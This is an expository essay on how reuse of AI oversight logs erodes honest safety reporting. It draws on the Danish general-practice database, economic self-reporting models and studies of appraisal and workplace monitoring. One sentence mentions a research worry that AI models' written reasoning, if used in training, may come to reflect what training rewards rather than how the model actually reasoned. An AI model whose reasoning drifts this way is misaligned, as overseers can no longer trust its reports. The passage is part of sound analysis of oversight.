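# Function Creep in AI Oversight Logs and Honest Safety Reporting

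## What oversight logs record and how function creep happens

Organisations that use artificial intelligence to help make decisions often record what the system did and what the people checking it did. An oversight log is such a record kept so that someone can examine the system's safety. Investigators use it to find out why a decision went wrong, and engineers use it to find faults before they cause damage. The European Union's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to be designed to keep logs automatically.

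Once a log exists, an employer can also use it to appraise staff, a company can mine it to improve a product, and a court can order its disclosure. Function creep is the usual name for this gradual spread of a system or dataset beyond the purpose for which people accepted it. How much it damages the log as a safety tool depends largely on candour, meaning whether people keep reporting what they know, including what reflects badly on themselves or their employer.

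### One log line and four readers

A hypothetical benefits office uses an AI system to recommend whether to approve or refuse each claim, and a caseworker makes the decision. The log for one claim contains the following:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Opened / decided | 12 March, 14:06:52 / 14:07:33 |
| Model version | 4.1.2 |
| Input reference | claim 88-2041 |
| Output | refuse (confidence 0.81) |
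| Reviewer | K. Holm |
| Reviewer's action | overrode the output, approved the claim |
| Stated reason | "Model read an old payslip again. Third time this week." |

A safety auditor would look first at the last row. Holm caught a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, and her remark points to a recurring fault that other caseworkers may have let through. The auditor would want the model version, to check whether an update introduced the fault, and the input reference, to find the payslip and reproduce the error. The auditor would need Holm's name only to ask her a follow-up question.

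Holm's manager has more use for the rows the auditor skims, which show that she spent 41 seconds on the claim and disagreed with the model. Over a month, the same fields show how fast each caseworker works and how often they disagree with the model, and either figure can go into an appraisal. A data analyst would ask for thousands of such entries and treat each override as a corrected answer for training the next version of the model, but would find the free text mostly a nuisance. Holm's remark, the sentence most useful to the auditor, could also do the most harm to her or her employer. A lawyer for someone whose claim the office refused that same week could use it as evidence that the office's own staff knew the model misread payslips while the office carried on using it.

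The software records the times, the model version, the input reference, the output and the reviewer's name as automatic entries, which nobody chooses to write. Holm cannot change these entries directly, but she can change the behavior they record, for instance by leaving claims open on her screen for longer. The stated reason is a discretionary entry, meaning that a person controls whether it exists or how it is worded. Holm could just type "Evidence reviewed", which would be true but wouldn't help an auditor. The override record, which shows that a human reviewer rejected or changed the output, is partly automatic and partly discretionary. The software writes it, but only when Holm disagrees with the model, and she can keep her override rate down by agreeing more often.

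A safety report is a separate account of a problem, error or near miss, which someone has to file so that others can fix it. If Holm never filed one about the payslips, probably nobody would notice. Reuse could therefore leave the automatic entries complete while the stated reasons become bland and people stop filing safety reports. Philip Agre's theory of capture, which concerns how people reorganise their work around the systems that record it, offers one explanation.

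### What makes it creep

In *The concept of function creep* (2021), the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops observed that hundreds of publications a year use the term "function creep" but that none had analysed the concept itself. He defines it as a change in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. The "proper activity" is what the system is supposed to do, which gives a baseline for judging change. "Transformative" means a change in kind, so a log that only grows longer is not an example of function creep. Imperceptible changes cause trouble because people cannot argue about a change they have not noticed.

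Ordinary innovation also puts old systems to new uses, and some of those uses are transformative too. Koops argues that function creep differs because people do not sufficiently acknowledge the change as transformative, so they do not have the discussion it calls for. Suppose the benefits office announces that override rates will count in appraisals and negotiates the rule with its staff. It has changed the log's purpose openly, though perhaps unwisely. If a manager instead starts asking the IT department for a monthly export, and a year later the export is used in every appraisal, the log has come to serve the same purpose through function creep. The word "creep" is pejorative, and Koops lists slowness, invisibility and stealth among its connotations. People who call a change "creep" are alleging that a series of small steps has added up to a change of direction, and they are demanding the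 debate that did not happen.

Arif Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, objects that this treats repurposing as an exception when it is how algorithmic systems normally work. A system that controls workers' access to company grounds can become a system for tracking attendance. Kornweitz thinks the belief that designers can control a system's use is what lets creep happen. He also thinks creep can happen without any change in what the system does. The United Nations World Food Programme had local partners enter aid recipients' biometric data into a database. When it announced a partnership with the American data-analytics firm Palantir to streamline its logistics, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would think they were supplying data to American agencies. By the Programme's account, Palantir had no access to that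 database, so the workers were in danger because of how others might imagine the data was being used.

Kornweitz seems right about logs on the first point, since managers can use a table of names and times for almost any purpose. This easy reuse explains why creep is common, but Koops's definition still holds because it separates the changes people had a chance to contest from those they did not. The Syrian case matters more for candour, because people decide how frankly to write based on the uses they expect, whether or not those uses ever happen.

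### The Danish general-practice database

Several research groups have followed the Danish General Practice Database (DAMD, from its Danish initials) from beginning to end. It was not an AI log, but its first purpose was close to that of an oversight log. It held data that family doctors produced in their work and was meant to help them find their own weak spots. In *The dark side of data ecosystems*, Aaen, Nielsen and Carugati (2022) studied the project over 15 years and attribute its collapse to function creep, stakeholder creep and data creep. They use "function creep" narrowly, for the addition of new functions, but the whole episode is function creep in Koops's sense. For an oversight log, the three mechanisms correspond to changes in what the log is for, who can read it and what it contains.

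A small group of doctors built the system around 2005. Wadmann and Hoeyer (2018), in *Dangers of the digital fit*, reconstructed its history from public documents and 15 interviews. One developer recalled a pilot in the late 1990s in which doctors had to spend a whole day every three months producing simple statistics on a single group of patients. The developers automated this work with a program called Sentinel Datafangst ("data catch"), which copied coded data from each practice's medical records every day. A quality unit named DAK-E turned the copies into reports. A doctor could now see all her diabetic patients at once, pick out those who had missed a check-up and compare her results with national averages. Even a doctor who later led the opposition remembered "a fantastic overview".

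From about 2010 researchers began to use the data, and some 80 projects eventually drew on it in anonymised form. The regional health authorities, which helped to pay for the system and felt they had gained little from it, won a new collective agreement with the doctors that year. The agreement let them pursue quality monitoring across general practice and hospitals, and it gave patients access to their own data through a public web portal, Sundhed.dk. The portal's working title was "the snitch", because its planners imagined patients checking whether doctors had billed for services they never delivered. By 2012 the regions aimed to use the data for audit and planning, and in 2013 the national government was promoting health data as a source of economic growth. A system for monitoring patients could now potentially be used to monitor doctors as well. Wadmann and Hoeyer conclude that audit,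 healthcare management and economic growth seem to have been no more than policy ambitions. The doctors who disputed these ambitions still reacted strongly, much as the aid workers in Syria did to Palantir.

**New stakeholders.** Each new function brought new users, and others asked for access. Before the 2013 contract negotiations, the head of a division in one region telephoned the developer to ask for the diagnoses of patients who had received conversation therapy. He wanted to check whether doctors were claiming the therapy fee for anything else. The State Serum Institute, a body under the Ministry of Health, requested a copy of the entire database. DAK-E's staff say it refused both the regions and the Institute. But DAK-E did not control what happened to the records patients could print from the portal. Some patients told their doctors that insurers or municipal authorities had pressed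 them for printouts, which spared those bodies from having to obtain a doctor's certificate. Nobody knows how often this happened. Even a conscientious custodian who refuses such requests can't protect records that patients can be pressured into printing.

Function creep can happen when a database collects more data than was approved. In *Health Data Ecosystems*, John Mark Burnett (2022) compared what the authorities had approved with what DAK-E collected. The National Board of Health first approved DAK-E's database for diabetes, and later also for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, heart failure and depression. Its legal status as a "clinical quality database" removed the usual need for patients' explicit consent, but restricted it to named diseases and to improving treatment. In September 2014 the Danish Broadcasting Corporation reported that the database, which covered three quarters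 of the population, held identifiable data on 704 diagnoses.

Part of the explanation is that the 2010 agreement obliged doctors, who had once been able to send the portal only selected data, to supply far more. The developers therefore reset the program to copy everything except case notes. Carugati reports in *With great data comes great responsibility* that the agreement also made the program compulsory, and that more than 96% of general practitioners took part by 2013.

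Records also changed meaning when they were transferred, because the portal used different diagnostic codes. The automatic translation turned some codes for mental strain into a diagnosis of pyromania. Lageson (2026), in *Criminal Data Function Creep*, documents the same hazard with higher stakes. She compared public and private records on 104 New Jersey residents and found incorrect and misleading data in commercial background checks. Companies build these checks from criminal records that courts and police created to process cases. Many of the people affected gave up trying to correct the errors.

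For years most Danish doctors noticed none of this, because the copying took no effort on their part. Wadmann and Hoeyer attribute the collapse to this convenience. New purposes could be added without asking the doctors, so nobody had to settle who was entitled to what. The question came up in 2013, when contract talks broke down, partly over the regions' demand for performance data on individual doctors, and the government prepared a law to compel reporting under threat of fines. A group of doctors began tracing where their data went. Two of them reported DAK-E and a regional government to the police, and on the day before the law was due to take effect they and about 70 colleagues uninstalled the program. Some 20,000 citizens asked to opt out. In the autumn of 2014 the authorities decided that the collection was probably illegal and suspended it, and the database was destroyed in 2015.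 Doctors and regions took until 2017 to agree on collecting selected data for selected purposes. Langhoff, Amstrup and colleagues (2018), in *Infrastructures for healthcare*, call the underlying danger "reverse synergy", meaning that an actor or purpose added without much thought can damage a system that was working well for everyone already in it.

The Danish case provides little evidence about candour. The doctors withdrew their data, but none of these accounts measures whether they had coded less honestly beforehand. Wadmann and Hoeyer cite earlier research in which health professionals reported strategically once they knew that the data were used for control, and Carugati warns that building sanctions or incentives into such a system threatens the validity of its data, but neither point is a finding about DAMD. The case does hint at when function creep affects candour. The doctor who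 spoke of a fantastic overview said she had "coded everything" for ten years, until she learned how widely the data were shared. Reuse she didn't know about could not have influenced what she wrote. If that holds generally, function creep damages candour late, and perhaps suddenly, when people find out about it.

### Two claims about scrutiny

The Danish officials also had a case. One argued that a customer who pays a considerable sum on behalf of taxpayers and patients may fairly want to see how the provider does the job. Another suspected that a few clinics were doing it badly. Their view rests on the general claim that people keep better records and behave better when they know they may be scrutinized. On this account, because Holm knows that her manager or a court may read the log, she opens the payslip every time, writes a reason that a stranger could follow, and reports the fault promptly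 in case someone later asks why she kept quiet.

The opposing claim is that people write less in a record and report fewer problems when they think it may be used in an appraisal, a disciplinary case or a lawsuit. On this view, Holm types "Evidence reviewed", lets doubtful outputs stand when an override would count against her, and mentions the payslips to a colleague over lunch rather than in the log.

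Both claims could be true at once, of different entries or different people, but they are hard to tell apart. If reports of payslip errors fall by half after managers gain access to the log, the office may have half as many errors, or it may have the same number and staff may be reporting fewer of them. Only a measure of errors that does not depend on what staff choose to report can show which is true.

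## Theory: why reuse changes what people report

A caseworker like Holm who spots a problem can report it or keep quiet, and either choice may harm her. Economists who study law enforcement compare these harms. A simple version of their calculation shows how reusing a log could reduce reporting, and why no one could detect the drop from the log alone.

### A simple reporting decision

Five quantities enter the decision:

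- *b* is the reporter's own benefit from getting the problem fixed.
- *p* is the chance that someone discovers the problem anyway.
- *F* is the penalty for having hidden it.
- *q* is the chance that someone reuses the report for discipline.
- *s* is the penalty the reporter then suffers.

If Holm reports, she gains *b* and expects to lose *qs*, the penalty multiplied by its chance. If she keeps quiet, she expects to lose *pF*. She therefore reports when *b* − *qs* is greater than −*pF*, which is the same as saying

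*b* + *pF* > *qs*.

Both chances are the ones she believes in, whether or not she is right.

Suppose that 1,000 real incidents happen in a year and that one person notices each. Let *b* be spread evenly from 0 to 4 across those people, with *pF* = 2 and *s* = 10. These numbers are illustrative. At *q* = 0.1, the expected penalty is 1 for reporting and 2 for hiding, so everyone reports, even people who gain nothing from the repair. At *q* = 0.3, the expected penalty for reporting rises to 3, and only the three quarters of people whose *b* is above 1 report. At *q* = 0.5, it rises to 5, and only the quarter whose *b* is above 3 report.

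| Chance of reuse (*q*) | Expected penalty for reporting (*qs*) | Real incidents | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1,000 | all | 1,000 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 1,000 | three quarters | 750 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1,000 | one quarter | 250 |
| 0.5, with safer work | 5 | 800 | one quarter | 200 |

Reporting holds steady until *q* passes 0.2, then falls to zero by 0.6. Real people differ in what they fear as well as in what they gain, so a real decline would be smoother, but people in an office could still keep reporting through years of occasional reuse and then quickly stop.

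Reports with the lowest *b* disappear first, and *b* measures the benefit to the reporter, not to the public. A misread payslip can cost a claimant a month's rent without affecting Holm at all. People also risk more when they report their own mistakes. If *s* were 20 for these mistakes, nobody would report them at *q* = 0.3, while three quarters of people would still report problems with a penalty of 10.

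### Safer work or silence

Discipline may also make people more careful. In the table's last row, the threat of discipline has cut incidents from 1,000 to 800. A quarter of the people who notice an incident report it, so the office receives 200 reports. A manager who compares this with the 1,000 reports received at *q* = 0.1 sees a fall of 80%. Incidents have fallen by only 20%, and 600 now go unreported, up from none.

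The manager cannot work this out from the log, because the number of reports is the number of incidents multiplied by the share that people report. Two hundred reports could come from 200 incidents if staff report all of them, from 800 if they report a quarter, or from 2,000 if they report a tenth. An audit can estimate that share. Suppose an auditor re-examines a random tenth of all claims and finds 80 incidents, of which staff had reported 20. The share reported is then a quarter, so 200 reports imply 800 incidents. This works only if auditors find nearly every incident in the claims they check and staff can't tell in advance which claims those will be.

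Harsher discipline also has limited power to prevent incidents. Someone who would hide an incident expects to lose *pF*, here 2, however severe the penalty for reporting it, so raising *s* from 10 to 20 gives that person no new reason to take care. Raising *pF* gives them more reason to take care and also increases reporting. At *q* = 0.5, doubling *pF* to 4 would raise reports from 250 to 750 per 1,000 incidents.

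### When penalties and reporting go together

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to a standard economic model in which an authority catches only some of the people who cause harm. They found that self-reporting saves the authority money, because it need not detect the people who come forward, and reduces those people's risk, because they face a certain sanction instead of an uncertain one.

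Suppose a polluter faces a one-in-five chance of a fine of 10, an expected loss of 2. If the authority charges slightly less than 2 to anyone who owns up, the polluter does better by reporting, and polluting remains almost as expensive as before. In the terms used above, *q* is now 1, *s* is just under 2, and all 1,000 people report. Full reporting is therefore possible even when everyone who reports is punished, provided the punishment is milder than the expected punishment for hiding.

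The scheme needs people who already know what they have done, an authority with a real chance of catching them otherwise, and penalties that the authority controls. Automatic entries help with the second condition, since an auditor can use times and outputs to find failures that nobody reported. When several parties want to use an oversight log, the third condition fails because no single authority controls all the penalties. Holm's manager can promise to go easy on people who report, but that promise does not bind a claimant's lawyer or the next manager. Each new reader brought in by function creep may add a penalty that nobody considered when the promise was made.

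### Records that incriminate the organisation that makes them

A penalty for hiding problems works only on people who know about them. Organisations often have to search for their own faults, so they can avoid the penalty by not looking. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, examined this problem for companies subject to pollution law. During a costly review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, the Coors Brewing Company discovered that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. After Coors disclosed this, the state health department sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never have known about otherwise.

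In their model, a firm does not know what harm it causes until it pays for an investigation, which also creates records. The regulator is therefore more likely to catch a firm that has investigated and not fixed the problem than one that never investigated. In one of their examples, the two chances are 30% and 15%. Suppose a harm of 100 would cost 60 to repair (these amounts are illustrative). To make a firm that has found the harm repair it, the regulator sets the fine at about 333, so that 30% of the fine equals the harm. But a firm that has not investigated expects to pay only 15% of 333, or 50. Investigating and repairing would cost it at least 60, so it prefers not to know, even though everyone else would benefit from the repair. The firm also risks finding harms that are too expensive to repair, and its own records would then make a fine for them more likely.

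Their remedy is a higher fine for firms that did not investigate. If that fine is about 667, the firm that did not investigate also expects to pay 100, so it no longer gains from ignorance. Firms that do investigate are still fined for harm they leave in place, so they still have a reason to prevent it.

A regulator can seldom observe how hard a firm has looked for violations, so Pfaff and Sanchirico propose using visible clues, such as how the regulator detected the violation. Suppose that internal documents revealing the violation turn up in 70% of cases against firms that investigated and in 20% of cases against firms that did not. The expected fine equals the harm for both kinds of firm if the fine is one and a third times the harm when there is such a document and eight times the harm when there is none. (The article's text gives the first figure as one-third, but the expected fines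 equal the harm only with one and a third.) Under this scheme, the benefits office would face a lighter penalty if a lawyer proved the payslip fault from Holm's remark than if an outsider uncovered it and the office had no record of having checked. Criminal enforcement by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) generally does the opposite, punishing a firm more heavily if it knew of the violation.

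The regulator could also lower the penalty for violations that firms disclose. This too would reward firms for looking, but only if they report honestly. Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that a firm might admit lesser violations hoping the regulator will search less hard for serious ones. If so, a rise in reports is poor evidence of candour. The model also treats the firm as a single decision-maker, but the person who notices a fault is rarely the one who decides whether to investigate it.

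American states have tried cruder protections. When Guerrero and Innes wrote, 21 of them had passed some form of "audit privilege", which limits the use of a firm's self-audit as evidence, and some also gave immunity from penalties. Guerrero and Innes compared industries across states from 1989 to 2003. Privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution, apparently by encouraging firms to audit themselves, while sweeping immunity increased it because firms had less reason to prevent it. States that passed these laws may have differed in other ways, and the data concern firms, not employees. Still, the pattern is what the theory would predict.

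### Judging decisions before their results are known

If staff care about looking capable, an employer can distort a record without punishing anyone for what is in it. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, studied an expert whose employer wants to judge her ability. The employer sees the consequence of her decision (whether it turned out right) and may also see the decision itself.

In Prat's example, an expert must say which of two equally likely states of the world holds, 1 or 0. Half of all experts are able. An able expert always recognises state 1 but can only guess when the state is 0, and a poor expert guesses in both. If the employer sees only whether the answer was right, the expert does best by following her own information, and she is right five times in eight. If the employer also sees the answer, saying "1" makes her look able, because able experts are better at recognising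 state 1. She would then want to say "1" even when her information points to 0. Her answer would no longer depend on what she knows, so it would be right only half the time and the employer would learn nothing about her ability.

Holm has an incentive to give the answer that looks competent, even without any threat of discipline. If her managers think that good caseworkers mostly agree with the AI system, she gains by accepting an output she doubts. If they admired overrides, she would gain by overriding too often.

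Showing the decision does no harm when neither answer makes the expert look much more able than the other. In the example, this happens once able experts recognise state 0 at least three times in four. The employer then gets equally good decisions and a better idea of who is able. Prat also finds that employers can safely see more of the decision when they are more likely to see its consequence, because the fear of being proved wrong discourages conformity. Appraisal by override rate meets this condition poorly, because the override is visible the same afternoon, while an appeal may take months to show who was right, and many claimants never appeal.

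Once the expert has decided, the employer always gains by looking at the decision, and gains most in the cases where a promise not to look would have produced better decisions. This partly explains function creep. A manager who already has a log on the server has a good reason to open it, and the harm falls on future entries.

Prat assumes that reputation is the expert's only reward, that the employer cannot tie pay to results, and that the expert does not know her own ability. Relaxing the last assumption weakens the result but does not remove it. As possible support, Prat cites research in which American pension funds did worse than mutual funds. Pension investors question fund managers closely about strategy, while mutual fund investors mostly look at yearly returns. This fits the theory, but it is weak evidence because the two kinds of fund differ in many other ways.

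### Measures that become targets

Managers often read a monthly rate rather than individual entries. Campbell's law, named after the American social scientist Donald Campbell, is that the more people rely on such a figure to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor.

Police clearance rates, the share of recorded crimes that officers solve, illustrate both effects. Where superiors judged American police departments by this rate, some officers left complaints unrecorded or waited to record them until they had solved the case, which made the rate misleading. Some burglars also earned lighter sentences by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some they had not committed, so the pressure to raise the rate distorted sentencing too. An override rate could go wrong in the same two ways. A caseworker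 who lowers hers by accepting bad outputs makes the record less accurate and refuses more people money they are owed. Rewarding a high number of near-miss reports would not solve the problem, since staff could file trivial ones.

The law is a generalisation from cases, without an equation or a threshold at which the damage begins. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, and he thought that some official figures, such as the American cost-of-living index, were largely unaffected. Outside scrutiny can help. When schools in Texarkana paid contractors according to pupils' gains in test scores, an outside evaluator discovered that the contractors were teaching the answers. AI researchers raise a similar worry about the reasoning that AI models write out before they answer. If developers use this reasoning to train the models, it may come to reflect what the training rewards rather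 than how a model reached its answer.

### Work reorganised around the record

The economic models start with a person who has information and decides whether to disclose it. Agre's *Surveillance and capture* starts earlier, with how the work is designed. He contrasts surveillance, usually pictured as a secret police force or Big Brother watching people who otherwise carry on as before, with "capture", in which an organisation rearranges an activity so that computers can track it. Agre (2001) later described capture as a reconstruction of the traditional methods of systems analysis, so it can happen without anyone intending to spy.

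Capture has five phases. In the benefits office they might go as follows:

1. Analysis: someone studies how caseworkers handle claims and divides the work into basic units, such as opening a claim, accepting an output, overriding it and giving a reason.
2. Articulation: designers decide how the units may fit together, in what Agre calls a "grammar of action". They might allow a reason after an override but not after an acceptance.
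3. Imposition: the office makes staff work this way, partly by instruction and partly through a screen that will not close a claim until the caseworker has chosen a button.
4. Instrumentation: the software collects the records, and staff begin to arrange their work with the records and their consequences in mind.
5. Elaboration: the office stores, audits and analyses the records, merges them with others, and may redesign the work in response.

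Function creep belongs mostly to the fifth phase, but the record has lost information well before then. Suppose Holm accepts an output because the decision is right, but suspects that the AI system misread a date in reaching it. She isn't afraid to record that doubt, but the grammar has no place for it, so an auditor will see an ordinary acceptance.

Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, extend Agre's theory to accountability, which he had not written about. They examine the records that organisations keep so that others can hold them to account for their algorithms, and argue that a demand for records can reorganise work just as a demand for efficiency can. They also argue that this demand often adds a second layer to a system that already tracks people, which they call "capture within captured".

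The main illustration is an algorithm that checks office attendance by counting employees' badge taps. Employment and data-protection rules lead the employer to document how the algorithm works, and employees may learn its thresholds from that documentation. Some then start "coffee badging", which means tapping in briefly and leaving. The employer may respond with a stricter measure, as Amazon did when it required visits to last at least two hours, and the new measure needs new records. This loop is plausible, but the example does not show that accountability records caused it, because an employee could also learn that taps count from a single warning letter.

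Accountability capture can make records better or worse. Chappidi and colleagues expect some people to document their work more carefully and others to evade the record, and their survey of 100 practitioners contains accounts of both. The theory is weak in that it does not predict which response will prevail. The reporting model makes a prediction, but only for someone who can estimate the penalties and probabilities involved.

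The two explanations have different remedies. If fear of discipline stops Holm from reporting, a rule against using the log to discipline staff should lead her to report again, provided she believes it. If the form has no place for her doubt, that rule won't help, and the office will have to redesign the form or ask her directly.

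## Experiments on monitoring, appraisal and liability

A researcher can test whether reuse changes what people write in a record by asking similar people to write the same record and varying only its stated purpose. Organisational psychologists have run this test on staff appraisals since the early 1950s. Other experiments resemble AI oversight more closely, but they vary who can see the work, whether an employer monitors it or what a jury learns about it, rather than the record's purpose.

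### Ratings that decide someone's pay

Taylor and Wherry predicted in 1951 that managers would rate staff more generously when the ratings decided pay or promotion than when they served research or staff development. About half of the later studies supported the prediction. *Where all the Children are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1998) pooled 22 experiments that varied the purpose of the ratings, with a total sample of 57,775. On average, ratings that counted for pay or promotion were a quarter of a standard deviation higher (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.38). Noise in ratings makes a real difference look smaller than it is, and correcting for it raised the estimate to 0.32 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a gap of that size would move an average employee to about the 63rd percentile of ratings given for research.

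The sample is large, but three studies supplied 92% of it, so Jawahar and Williams gave every study equal weight. Weighting by sample size would have given an uncorrected gap of 0.40, or 0.31 without the largest study. The results also varied far more than chance would explain. They estimated that the true gap ranges from −0.46 to 1.11 across settings, so people in some workplaces may rate more harshly when pay is at stake.

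The gap was 0.41 in real workplaces and only 0.09 in laboratories, where raters usually judge strangers and the rating has no consequences. It was 0.50 when the raters worked in organisations and 0.22 when they were students. Managers who rated their subordinates showed a gap of 0.40, while subordinates who rated their managers showed one of 0.09. Some of these groups contain only six or eight studies, but the pattern is consistent. People shade a rating when it has consequences for someone they must keep working with, so a laboratory experiment with no real stakes will probably understate the effect of reuse on a log.

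Generous ratings can still be informative. If every manager added the same amount, the best employees would still rank highest. Jawahar and Williams cite mixed evidence on whether generous ratings are less informative. One earlier review found that job interviews predicted ratings collected for research (a correlation of 0.47) better than ratings used for pay and promotion (0.36), which suggests that the latter contained less information. Another review found that two mental-ability tests predicted pay-and-promotion ratings better, but it had only ten studies and 581 people for those ratings.

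In a benefits office, the closest equivalent to these ratings would be a senior caseworker's scores for a sample of colleagues' overrides. Holm's remark about the payslips is different because it criticises the software and perhaps her employer, so it does not involve generosity toward a colleague. The raters also knew the purpose of their ratings before they wrote them, whereas in function creep the eventual purpose is often hidden. Jawahar and Williams considered an employer who collects ratings "for research" and then uses them to make decisions about staff. They call this "a one-time solution at best", and at worst dishonest. This is their judgement, not a result, but it fits the experience of the Danish doctor who coded everything until she learned where the data went.

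### A curtain in a phone factory

Workers also adjust what they show when they cannot control who is watching. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied a Chinese factory that was then the world's second-largest mobile phone producer. Its managers could see across floors as long as several football fields, and every line displayed its output. Three Chinese-born American students worked on the lines for a month without telling their co-workers or supervisors that they were researchers.

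The students' co-workers taught them faster ways of doing each task, and to switch to the official method whenever a manager came into view. The official way to label chip covers required handling each circuit board twice. Workers instead scanned the labels while they were still on the roll, which one student found ten times easier, and then stuck them on with one hand, which she estimated was at least four times as fast as applying them one by one. Nobody earned more for this, since the factory paid a flat rate per shift. The suggestion boxes stayed empty, and workers hid their methods because explaining them took time and because a manager who saw someone departing from the posted procedure would blame that for any problem on the line.

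Each line also had a whiteboard on which a worker wrote the hourly output. One student noticed that the figure was always 240, whatever the factory's computer showed. The worker who kept another board explained that managers came to complain when output missed the target, and that the line always caught up by the end of the shift. Managers had accurate output figures that the computer recorded automatically, but workers could choose what to write on the whiteboards and invented those figures.

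Bernstein chose two lines at random and surrounded them with curtains for five months. He had planned to make the lines more visible, but changed his mind when a worker remarked that they would be far more productive if they were closed off. Each line ran a day and a night shift, which gave him four curtained groups to compare with 28 others. Output of defect-free devices rose from 216 to 240 an hour behind the curtains and fell from 219 to 218 on the other lines, a relative gain of about 12%. Bernstein describes the improvement as up to 10–15%, but it is nearer 7 or 8% in his models that adjust for differences between individual lines. The night shift believed the curtains were for the day shift, and its output rose too, so the workers were probably not just responding to being studied.

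Workers behind the curtain talked more openly about faults, at least among themselves. Some operated software in English, which they could not read, and had always waited for an engineer when a red error message appeared. On the first day they began copying the messages down, and a junior supervisor had them translated and posted the translations beside the computer. The students counted 16 changes that workers tried in the first week.

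But the workers moved the whiteboard outside the curtain and kept writing smoothed figures on it, while screens inside showed the true count. Privacy made them more candid with one another but not with management. If caseworkers behave the same way, a private channel for discussing an AI system's mistakes will help them cope with those mistakes, but the people who could repair the system may still not hear about them.

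The study covers one factory and two curtained lines. Bernstein could not take the curtains down to see whether output fell again, because the product mix changed and more than half of the workers did not return after the Chinese New Year. He measured output and defects, not accidents or reports of problems. Some of the hidden shortcuts involved protective equipment, such as gloves with the fingertips cut off, and a safety inspector might have judged them less favorably than the workers did. Bernstein also cites research by Mas and Moretti in which supermarket cashiers worked faster when a quick colleague could see them, so visibility sometimes helps.

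### What electronic monitoring does on average

Most research on workplace monitoring measures only whether it is present. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples from 63 studies. The results are correlations, which range from −1 to 1. A correlation of 0.1 means that monitoring accounts for about 1% of the variation in an outcome.

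| Outcome | Samples | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Counterproductive behavior | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

Counterproductive behavior includes loafing, wasting the employer's resources and mistreating colleagues. The employees or their co-workers reported it, so this measure depends on candor too. If monitored staff are also more guarded in surveys, the true correlation could be higher.

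None of these outcomes is error reporting. Siegel and colleagues had hoped to learn whether the purpose of monitoring matters, which is closer to the question of reuse, but there were too few studies. Only two samples measured performance when employees understood the monitoring to be for their own development. The estimate was zero, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.17, which is compatible with a modest benefit or a modest harm. Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, examined the characteristics of monitoring more closely and found that workers have more positive attitudes when organisations monitor openly and less invasively. They also found that monitoring without an explicit purpose brought no gain in performance. Employers therefore have some reason to state what a log is for, but neither meta-analysis examined what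 happens when an employer states one purpose and later adds another.

Feedback made a larger difference. When employees received feedback from the monitoring system, the correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.27, compared with −0.02 when they did not. The correlation with job satisfaction was −0.31 with feedback and −0.10 without it. These figures compare different studies, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap. Still, it would make sense for people to react more strongly to monitoring when they keep seeing its results.

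### When monitoring reduces cheating and when it adds to it

Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, first surveyed more than 100 American employees and found that the monitored ones admitted to more rule-breaking, such as stealing equipment or working slowly on purpose. Employers may monitor people because they break rules, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They gave 200 employees tasks, told half that they were under electronic surveillance, and then gave everyone a chance to cheat. The monitored half cheated more. They were also more likely to hold the person in charge of the surveillance responsible for their own behavior, and Thiel and colleagues attribute the extra cheating to this. Their article, written for managers, gives the direction of these effects but not their size. The meta-analysis by Siegel and colleagues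 already includes a 2021 study by Thiel's group, so the article and the meta-analysis are not independent evidence.

Fair treatment weakened the effect. The researchers varied how respectfully the administrator behaved and whether participants received the cash they had been promised. Among monitored participants, those who felt fairly treated cheated less. An employer who promises that a log is for safety and then uses it in appraisals also breaks a promise. Breaking a promise about data may have the same effect as breaking one about money, but this is only a reasonable guess.

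A field experiment with telemarketers points the other way. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* describes how a company misreported to its callers the number of bad calls it had found, so that monitoring seemed weaker than it was, and cheating rose. A substantial number of callers did not take advantage, however, and the researchers surveyed staff about their attitudes to the company to find out why. The experiment varied callers' belief about the chance of being caught, which the reporting model treats as a reason both to take care and to own up.

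Other results favour monitoring. In *The Invisible Eye?*, a pair of field studies, call-centre staff handled calls better when they were electronically assessed more often. The frequency was not randomised, so the link may arise because good managers both assess more often and run better teams. Thiel and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring has deterred theft by restaurant workers. Siegel and colleagues cite research in which airline captains cut their fuel use, especially when they had a set limit to meet. Siegel and colleagues also excluded hospital hand-washing studies from their own averages because hand-washing is a single, well-defined behaviour, so their finding of no effect on performance may not apply to simple procedures.

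In each of these successes, the employer already knew what it wanted done and could measure it directly, as it can with a stolen steak or a litre of fuel. The benefits office could probably use its log in the same way to make caseworkers open every payslip before deciding a claim. It is harder to get people to report an unexpected fault by monitoring them, because the employer does not know there is anything to report. Better compliance with procedures is therefore poor evidence that people will also be candid, and compliance could easily improve in an office while candour declined.

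### Jurors and the radiologist who disagreed

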